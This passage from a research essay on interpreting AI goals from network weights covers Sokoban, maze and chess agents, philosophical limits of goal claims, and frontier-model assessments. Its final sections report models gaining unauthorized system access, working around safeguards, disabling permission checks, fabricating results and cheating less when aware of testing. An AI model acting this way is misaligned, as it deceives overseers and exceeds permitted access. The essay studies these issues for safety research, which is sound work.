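Both successors, then, relied more heavily on data as they scaled up, and Cao and colleagues relied on it most. They argue that the weights alone don't specify which division corresponds to mechanisms the model uses, so activations have to supply the missing constraint. They also dropped two of VPD's requirements, that the parts add up to the original weights and that the output survive arbitrary ablations, after finding that these gave mixed or worse results. The parts therefore have to match the matrix only on the kinds of activations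 that the text produced, and could behave quite differently from it on others.

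## Small agents that plan: box-pushing, mazes and chess

Networks that play games are a more natural place to look for goals than language models, because they act to bring something about rather than predict text. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) has come closest to reading an agent's planning from its weights. The agent plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Other researchers have looked for goals and plans in networks that search mazes or play chess, but they relied almost entirely on activations.

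### A network that stores its next moves

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid of walls and floor. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied plays levels with four boxes on an 8×8 floor. During training it earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It solves 99.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty and 76.6% of a harder set. The second figure rises to 81.3% if the agent has to wait six steps before moving, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

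The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the level, and the network carries these numbers over from one move to the next.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels while the network played. In 20 of them, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction, such as down. Another 10 indicate the direction in which the agent will step from a square, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Sixteen others track the agent's next move or the positions of targets, boxes and the agent. The remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

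Some path channels hold moves that are more than about ten steps away, so the network can store two plans for the same square. For example, one box may have to cross the square to the right and another may have to cross it downward later.

### A plan on a small grid

The layers update the channels with convolution kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights, here 3×3, that computes a new number for each square from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbors. If the kernel from the "down" channel to itself has a large weight just above its center, a planned push down from one square leads to a planned push down from the square below it, which extends the plan forward. A large weight just below the center extends the plan backward, toward where the box has to come from. The network applies the same kernel at every square of every level.

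The following invented example has only two channels, "down" and "right". A box has two floor squares below it, followed by a target, and one floor square to its right, followed by a wall. The agent has room to push the box either way.

1. The plans start. The input weights put a 1 on the box's square in both channels. They also put a 1 in the down channel on the square just above the target, because a push from there would finish the job.
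2. The plans grow. In each round, plans from the box move one square forward and plans from the target move one square backward. Where they overlap, the numbers add up.
3. The plans stop when they reach the target or the box.
4. A plan that runs into a wall becomes −2 there, and this negative number travels back along the plan.
5. On each square, the direction with the higher number suppresses the other.

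| Round | Down: box's square | Down: one below | Down: two below | Right: box's square | Right: next square | Right: wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

By round 2, the two halves of the downward plan have met and strengthened each other. By round 4, the wall has made the whole rightward plan negative. On the box's square, "down" has a value of 2 and "right" has a value of −1, so the agent pushes the box down.

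In the real network, the same kernels carry both positive and negative numbers, so the network can abandon a bad route without a separate mechanism. Other kernels let a plan turn, but their weights are smaller, so plans mostly turn when they cannot continue straight.

### Where the evidence came from

| Part of the account | Found from | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Channels store planned moves | Activations during play | Erasing or overwriting the activations |
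| Plans start at boxes and targets | Weights | — |
| Kernels extend plans | Weights | Strengthening the kernels |
| Plans stop at targets and obstacles | Weights and activations | — |
| Obstacles prune plans | Weights and activations | Making negative activations positive |
| The strongest direction wins | Weights | Deleting the kernels between two directions |

The first step comes most directly from the weights. The part of the network that processes the picture has no non-linear operations, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights together, as Elhage and colleagues did for attention heads. This produced a set of 9×9 kernels that map pixel colors directly to the channels.

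The other kernels made sense only after someone had labeled the channels by watching the network play. The network has thousands of kernels, and the clear patterns for extending plans appear in averages over channels with related labels. The account therefore depends on behavior for its labels and most of its tests, and uses the weights to explain how one step of a plan leads to the next.

The tests support the labels well. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous move, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. They also tried to change the agent's action by overwriting channels. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels but only 53.2% with the channels for the agent's own movement, partly because the movement channels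 matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

To test pruning, they looked for moments when a plan shrank suddenly next to a square with a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This preserved the plan 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, possibly because negative activations in the short-term channels also help choose between directions.

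The account also suggested a fix for a failure found in earlier work, where the agent could not solve levels much larger than the ones it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues saw that activations faded as a plan grew longer, so they multiplied the kernels that update the channels by 1.2. The agent could then solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on one 40×40 level.

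### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial. 21 channels have no labels, and the tidy kernels are averages. Most of the individual kernels they display differ from the ideal pattern, often by a shift or an extra square or two. They also predicted each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the agent's future moves. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels. These figures are underestimates, because the formula leaves out rejected plans and gradual changes in strength.

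Each layer also has a second memory, which the account mostly leaves out. Replacing this memory's contents with their average at the start of each move lowered performance by about 21%.

The account also does not explain when the agent switches between boxes. To save walking, the agent sometimes pushes one box for a few steps, then another, then the first again. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Nobody has bounded how often these gaps would make the account predict the wrong move. The general design seems stable, though. Four more networks trained from different random starts developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them also had kernels that make directions compete.

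### What the Sokoban agent is aiming at

The kernels that start backward plans respond to red pixels. Taufeeque and colleagues know from the game's design, not from a behavioral test, that red marks a target. The weights are therefore evidence that the agent plans to bring boxes to red squares, even on untried levels. But calling the red end of a plan the goal requires knowing what the game is about. Someone without that knowledge would see only chains of numbers growing from red and brown pixels until they meet.

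Reading these kernels could, in principle, reveal a wrong goal. If an agent had learned to push boxes into a corner because the targets were usually there, its backward plans might start at the corner rather than at red pixels. An analyst might notice this before testing the agent on a level with the targets elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues had no such agent to try this on.

They claim to have settled whether mesa-optimizers, trained systems that pursue a goal through their own internal reasoning, exist among agents. The evidence for internal planning is strong. They also compare the path activations to a learned measure of how good each move is, since useful routes have high activations and blocked ones have negative activations. This comparison is looser, because the activations do not decrease with route length, although every step reduces the reward.

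### Finding plans with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found plans in another Sokoban agent with the same basic design. They first guessed that, for each square, the agent might represent the direction from which it will next step there and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these directions from the agent's activations. The correct answers came from recordings of 3,000 games, so the probes learned to find whatever predicted the agent's later behavior.

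The predictions formed connected routes when drawn on the board, and these seemed to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had extra time to think. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one, then changing the activations to favor the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the change concerned its own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box's path. Changes based on random probes succeeded at most 34% of the time.

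These experiments are good evidence that the plans influence behavior, but they do not show how the network produces the plans. Taufeeque and colleagues explain how it does. They also found that overwriting path channels controlled the agent better than using probes from earlier work, especially for the agent's own movements (53.2% against 20.7%). A probe can put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

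Finding the algorithm may also be harder to automate than finding the plans. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. The agents had no web access. On average, the teams rediscovered 75.8% of the findings by Bush and colleagues. They did best on the findings from probes and missed the two-way search.

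### Cheese or corner

A maze-solving network is a more direct test case for goals because it learned the wrong one. During training, the cheese it was meant to reach was always in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for these goals inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

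They first studied its behavior in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose. Three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

They then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found that 11 tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activations of those 11 channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the network's preferred move at the decision point in 40% of mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network to a chosen part of the maze.

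The channels are good evidence that the network uses the cheese's position to decide where to go. But moving the cheese steered the network better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track that position too. The study explains less about the unintended goal. Mini and colleagues found a change to the activations that drew the network toward the corner, but reversing it did not make the network avoid the corner. They did not derive either goal from the weights, and they chose this network because its failure was already known.

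### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 109-million-parameter transformer from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally searches through possible moves, but they used the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not.

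The network has a separate list of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. The effect was unusually large for the square where the third move would land (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply). Replacing that square's activations midway through the network reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares not directly involved, the equivalent fall was from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

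*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position. All the evidence came from running the network.

Later work showed that the look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output step to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have played at each one. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that the look-ahead still worked much as usual in these puzzles. But the later layers increasingly favored safe moves, and most of the winning lines involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues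 reduced how much the opponent's threats influenced the network, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues could not have noticed this problem, because they kept only puzzles the network solved. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the winning move in all 8,648 cases. The modular-addition networks Swaroop trained on corrupted answers had a similar problem, since their weights contained a working algorithm that other weights overrode.

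Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a related mistake in another Leela network. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and an immediate checkmate only 28.8%. They traced the mistake to features that overemphasized defense. They found those features in recorded activations, and the mistake was visible in the network's output from the start.

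### Predicting a failure before anyone sees it

No published study appears to have used an agent's weights to predict that it would pursue a goal in a harmful or mistaken way before anyone had seen it do so. One Sokoban experiment comes close. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected from the mechanism that the agent prefers the route that connects to the target first, rather than the shortest one. The two preferences are hard to tell apart in ordinary play, because plans grow one square at a time and shorter routes usually connect sooner. The same difficulty arises with the mouse whose cheese is usually in the corner.

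To separate them, the researchers wrote two unfinished plans into the network's memory, one for a 13-square route and one for a 7-square route, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route, although every step reduces the reward. When the longer route had three squares left to complete and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one.

The researchers correctly predicted a preference that differs from the training reward, though the box still reached the target. But they based the prediction on activations as well as weights, and tested it on a single level. They also had to insert the two plans themselves, so they did not show that the agent would make this choice from a normal start.

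Other attempts to predict how agents will behave in new situations do not identify a mechanism. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains a second network to estimate, from an agent's weights, how much reward the agent will collect in new environments. This second network learns from agents that have already been run and scored, and a low predicted score does not show what the agent would do instead. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* bases its predictions on the training process rather than the finished weights.

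Language models can now read the weights of some very small agents. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a mid-sized open model the 1,218 weights of networks that play repeated two-player games. The model could not run the networks. In 34 of 36 attempts, it correctly stated what a network would do after each of 15 sequences of moves by the opponent. In 62 of 66, it recovered a program that matched the network on every sequence of up to ten moves. The model therefore predicted behavior from weights alone, though for networks this small, querying the network in 256 situations was also enough to recover the program.

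The model did much worse at finding mistakes. Crayton altered one output of a network that had played optimally and asked the model where the network first went wrong. The model answered correctly in 5 of 18 attempts and repaired the network in 4. But when the model had to devise an optimal strategy itself and could write the strategy as a program, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

Stronger models can repair larger networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of a network that they already knew was failing to control a simulated car. The model changed 3.5% of the weights in a single attempt, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

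## From structure to goals: what a circuit is about

Taufeeque and colleagues could conclude that the Sokoban agent plans to bring boxes to targets only because they already knew that red pixels mark targets. The weights would do the same arithmetic if red marked a pit. This suggests a general argument that weights alone cannot establish a goal claim:

1. A network's weights determine a function that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers.
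2. A goal claim is a statement about what a system is trying to bring about in the world.
3. The function does not determine what in the world the numbers stand for.
4. A goal claim therefore also needs facts about how the network's inputs and outputs connect to the world.

Even optimists about reading networks accept much of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, but they also describe a network as a function from one embedding space to another. They count an activation pattern as a representation only if it corresponds to something in the input data, and so in the outside world. The harder questions are how much is missing from the weights and where an analyst could get it.

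### One set of weights, two operations

Suppose a network adds modulo 12, with one token for each number from 0 to 11. Now let the token for *n* stand for 2ⁿ modulo 13 instead:

| Old label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The same network now multiplies the numbers 1 to 12 modulo 13. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 8 × 3 = 11, which is correct because 24 − 13 = 11. This works for every pair, because 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ and the powers of 2 repeat every twelve steps modulo 13. The weights and the circles in the embedding have not changed. A proof that the network always adds correctly is also, after relabeling, a proof that it always multiplies correctly.

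A goal can depend on labels in the same way. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Suppose its circuit computes ReLU(70 − temperature) and sends the result to a heater. The heater warms the room until it reaches 70. If the same circuit controls an air conditioner instead, a room at 60 gets colder, and the air conditioner works harder as the temperature falls. Only the version with the heater aims at 70 in any useful sense. An analyst therefore has to know what the output does as well as what the input measures.

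### How much the structure settles

One reply is that a network's structure rules out most labelings. There are 479,001,600 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 11 to twelve tokens, and the network adds correctly under only four of them. One is the original labeling, and the other three multiply every number in it by 5, 7 or 11, modulo 12. With 5, for instance, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 3 + 8 = 11. If the network could also multiply modulo 12, only the original labeling would make all its answers correct. A language model has learned many more relations, so its structure could narrow down the possibilities much further.

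Some evidence suggests that language models learn structure of this kind. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick with GPT-3. The prompts contained small grids of 0s with a single 1, and a few examples named the direction of the 1. GPT-3 could then name directions that were missing from the examples, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the usual names no longer applied. The model had learned from text how directions relate to each other, but it needed the examples to map them onto the grids.

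Structure still does not determine what kind of thing the labels refer to. Addition modulo 12 describes both the hours on a clock and the twelve notes of an octave. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. He argued that we learn little more from a purely structural claim than how many things there are. For example, any twelve chairs have the structure of addition modulo 12 once someone numbers them.

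Goldstein and Levinstein agree that structure may not be enough to determine what something represents, and they discuss causal theories, which say that it also depends on what caused the representation. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera.

### Finding an algorithm in anything

The parts inside a network raise a different problem. Williams and colleagues recommend separating the vehicle of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, what the pattern stands for. An analyst free to choose the vehicles can find almost any computation in almost any system. The philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the right form. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical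 systems in general.

A common answer is that a system's parts must also affect one another in the way the algorithm requires. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows that this leaves hard cases. Its example is a task with two shapes and two faces, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. One circuit checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match and compares the results. Another checks the shapes but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, so none of its parts stores whether the faces match. An analyst can still work out whether they match from the shape check and the final answer. For example, if the shapes match and the answer is "yes", the faces must match too.

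The second circuit doesn't seem to represent whether the faces match, since it never uses that information. Geiger and colleagues discuss three requirements for representation: a vehicle must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the vehicle to misrepresent the property.

The problem is serious in practice. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an analyst can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights. When the task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, the mappings scored 100% on the standard test of overwriting activations. The models had learned nothing, so the mappings must have supplied the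 algorithm.

Requiring the mapping to be linear removes the difficulty, but an analyst may then miss information that a network stores non-linearly. The accounts of modular addition are fairly safe from this objection, because the Fourier transform is linear and researchers did not tune it to produce a match. A goal found with a flexible trained mapping would be much less convincing.

### Getting the missing facts without tests

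The argument shows that a goal claim needs facts from outside the weights, but not that those facts must come from behavioral tests. Designers, for instance, know the input and output encodings before they run the network. Geiger and colleagues argue that once the inputs and outputs have content, the parts between them can get content from the role they play. If the last two inputs are faces, a part that compares them represents whether the faces have the same expression; if they are arrows, it represents whether they point the same way.

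This works well for a board game but less well for a language model. The model's designers know which word a token stands for, but the word's connection to the world depends on human language. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats and that this text shapes the model, so a causal chain leads from cats to the model's activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote.

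Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the meaning of a model's outputs cannot be evidence of its intentions, because the outputs would have meaning only if the model already had those intentions. The dispute matters less for an agent that operates a computer, since a command to delete a file deletes it whether or not the command means anything.

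Training history is another possible source of content. According to teleological theories, what a state represents depends on what it was selected for. For example, toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. On these theories, it represents such objects because responding to them helped the toads' ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection for this to apply to language models. They don't think it matters that training adjusts weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

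This theory is unreliable for goals in the cases where safety researchers need it. The maze network was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner. If its goal is whatever the developers rewarded, then its goal is the cheese, even when it walks past the cheese to reach the corner. Defining its goal as whatever its behavior achieved during training doesn't distinguish the cheese from the corner, because the network reached both at once. Training history can help an analyst interpret a network's inputs, but it cannot show that the network learned the intended goal.

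### What makes something a goal

An analyst who knows what every part of a network represents still has to work out which parts are goals. Chalmers points out that the same proposition can be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition. It matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or aims to start one. Identifying the active concepts isn't enough to find the goals, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a system that represents an instruction not to kill humans.

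A prediction can look like a goal because both may involve the same numbers. Suppose part of a chess network estimates an 80% chance of winning after one move and 30% after another. The network plays to win if it chooses the move with the higher estimate, but the sign of a single weight may be enough to make it choose the lower one and play to lose. A program that only writes commentary could contain the same estimates. An analyst can read the sign of that weight, but only by tracing the estimate all the way to the choice of move.

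A network may also not represent value separately from probability. An 80% chance of a prize worth 1 and a 40% chance of a prize worth 2 both have an expected value of 0.8. If the network computes only the expected value, no part of it corresponds to the prize's probability or its worth.

A network may also store a description of a goal where it has no effect. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. They trained a probe on activations from just before the model started to reason. The probe identified 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, although it often labeled neighboring squares as goals too. But in preliminary experiments, overwriting the activations at these positions in a single layer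 did not change the model's moves. Overwriting all the layers at once did change them, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or the token just before the move.

This agent got its goal from the prompt. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would store lasting attitudes in its weights and currently active ones in its activations. The location of the goal square would then appear only in the activations, while the weights would contain something more general, such as a way of turning instructions into goals. A claim about such an agent's goals based on its weights would have to cover the instructions it might receive.

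It is also hard to tell a final goal from a means to it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by adding a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

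If the model valued the key only as a means, it should have ignored the key in the last two cases. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which need not make the key a final goal. An analyst could check the weights to see whether the circuits that steer the model toward a key depend on the presence of a door. If they do not, the model is not treating the key as a means to opening one, even if training favored keys for that reason.

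An agent can also miss a goal it is pursuing because it has mistaken beliefs. Arghal and colleagues used their probe to reconstruct the grid as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Overall, though, fewer moves were right on the reconstructed grid (82.5%) than on the real one (about 87%).

A goal can be more or less specific. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a mouse looks only for something yellow, and cheese is the only yellow thing in its maze, it is searching for cheese even though nothing inside it represents cheese as such. They argue that a goal depends partly on the environment and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

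Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals in raw weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. That conclusion is too strong, because the probes may have failed only because the method was poor. An analyst who knows the input encoding can calculate from the weights how each network would classify the examples in either task, and the language model in Crayton's experiment recovered whole game strategies from weights alone.

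### Goals as dispositions

Many of these problems become easier if a goal is not a part of the network. On one view, associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is a good way to explain and predict its behavior. The claim that the mouse wants the cheese and not the corner is then about what it would do in various mazes, including ones where the cheese is not in the corner.

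On this view, an account of a goal derived from weights is a prediction of behavior. Whether a key is a means or an end, for example, becomes a question about what the agent does when there is no door. Such an account can still be independent of behavioral tests, because independence depends on how the analyst reaches the prediction. An analyst could try to calculate from the weights where the mouse would go in mazes that nobody has built, just as one can work out the altered miniature's wrong answers at 999 from its weights.

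Chalmers contrasts two philosophers who asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behavior, while David Lewis allowed all the facts about the person as a physical system. Someone who reads weights is closer to Lewis's interpreter, and may use the mechanism to predict behavior even if they think having a goal is only a matter of behaving in certain ways.

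One difficulty with this view is that the analyst needs a model of the environment as well as the network. The weights determine how an agent responds to each input, but what it brings about also depends on how the world responds, as with the thermostat. The analyst also has to specify which circumstances count, and some are uninformative. Rajcic and Søgaard note that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy for finding cheese as any other. An agent may also fail to reach something because it lacks the ability rather than the goal.

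Some systems may not have dispositions stable enough to count as goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behavior of language models in games suggestive but inconclusive. If a model pursues different things depending on the wording of a request, an accurate account of its weights would predict that variation and not attribute a single goal to the model.

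## Why the method has not reached goal claims about frontier models

A developer who wanted to show from the weights that a frontier model will not work against its users would need:

1. a reading of the computation that turns the model's situation into its choices
2. a bound on how much the rest of the network could change those choices
3. an input distribution that covers the situations the model will meet in use
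4. a statement of the goal that is precise enough to check

The network that finds the largest of four numbers meets all four requirements, if "output the largest number" counts as a goal. Current work on frontier models falls well short on each.

### How far away each requirement is

The partial account of the Sokoban network is the closest anyone has come to reading an agent's aims, and its labels came from watching the agent play. In language models, existing accounts explain single predictions, and do so incompletely. A frontier model also takes many of its aims from its instructions, so an account would have to explain how the model turns any instruction into an aim, and what happens when an instruction conflicts with something the model learned in training.

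Researchers can bound the unexplained part of some one-layer networks, but in networks with several layers, the worst-case errors compound until the bound guarantees nothing. A useful bound would also have to be much tighter than the existing ones. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a 95.3% guarantee like the cubic proof's would leave 47 million of them uncovered, and a model with a hidden goal might act on it in only a handful.

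No formula describes the inputs a model will receive in real use, and developers can be wrong about what situation a model is in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An analyst who instead tried to cover every possible text would need a guarantee that holds for about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens, given a vocabulary of 50,000, and nearly all of those texts are gibberish.

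Nobody has stated a goal like "does not undermine its users" in a form that a program could check against weights. Developers instead use descriptions meant for judging transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has a measure called "evidence of misaligned goals". It covers signs that the model is inclined to actively undermine the work of its users, Anthropic or others. A reader can apply this to a conversation, but checking weights requires a condition on numbers. Narrower claims are only a little easier to check. To test the claim that "the model never deletes log files unless the user asked", a program can recognize the delete command, but deciding whether the user asked still takes judgment. Checking a claim about what the model's internal states represent also requires facts from outside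 the weights.

### The distance in numbers

| Network | Parameters | What researchers can account for |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's network for two numbers | 10 | Its accuracy, including how often and where it fails |
| ARC's network for three numbers | 32 | More or less everything |
| ARC's network for ten numbers | 432 | 5 of 16 hidden units, approximately |
| Networks that combine permutations of five objects | About 46,000 table entries | Accuracy of at least 95%, proved for 45 of 100 networks |
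| Four-layer language model | 67 million | Parts that predict text as well as the model did an eighth of the way through training |
| Twelve-layer language model | 85 million outside the embedding | Two memorized lines of Python |
| Qwen-3-8B | About 8 billion | Single matrices, divided with the help of recorded activations |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Undisclosed | No published account from the weights |

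*Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the size or architecture of Mythos 5, and outside researchers do not have its weights. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) puts the weights of advanced models in the terabytes. At two bytes per weight, one terabyte holds 500 billion weights, about 7,500 times as many as the four-layer language model has and 16 billion times as many as the largest network that ARC more or less understands. ARC failed when it moved from 32 parameters to 432, so size is not the only obstacle.

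### What developers rely on instead

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment (aims or behavior that the developer did not intend). The argument draws on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, and on a judgment about the training these models received. It also draws on a mostly behavioral alignment assessment of the models themselves.

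For Mythos 5.1, the assessment included an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations, in which two AI investigators each tried roughly 2,100 scenarios. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a safeguard or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal, a claim about goals that is supported by reading transcripts.

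Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool such an assessment, so it also examined the model's activations. It used natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced in May. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. A Claude-based investigator then compared these texts with what the model had written.

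In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tools for running code. The text decoded from its activations described the model as inventing the experiment. In another transcript, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well and nobody mentioned a test, but the decoded texts repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise.

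These findings go beyond what the outputs show, but they still depend on behavior. Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. If the model had never behaved suspiciously, the investigator would have had no flagged transcripts to examine. The training also does not explicitly reward the texts for being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, but *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that the method can still produce descriptions of thoughts the model never had.

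Anthropic's other 2026 cards use similar evidence. In June, Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses that Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some of its reckless actions, that they were transgressive. The November card for Mythos 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section on the model's internals and an evaluation of goal-guarding, which means behaving strategically in training to protect one's goals from change. No published assessment appears to support a claim about a frontier model's goals with evidence from the weights alone.

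Meanwhile, the behavioral evidence is getting harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

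A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that invites cheating and added a line to tell the models it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

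Some of the behavioral evidence is reassuring. A model could try to avoid detection by misbehaving too rarely for tests to catch. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, Anthropic asked it to take a specific action 1% of the time. When the prompt included no source of randomness and no procedure for generating it, the model never took the action in 4,000 attempts. It therefore seems unable to use this strategy without such help.

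### Objections to the mechanistic program

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field should assume mechanistic interpretability will not work out. They argue that people can only use an explanation about a paragraph long, and that if a paragraph could capture a model with terabytes of weights, a much smaller model could have done the same job.

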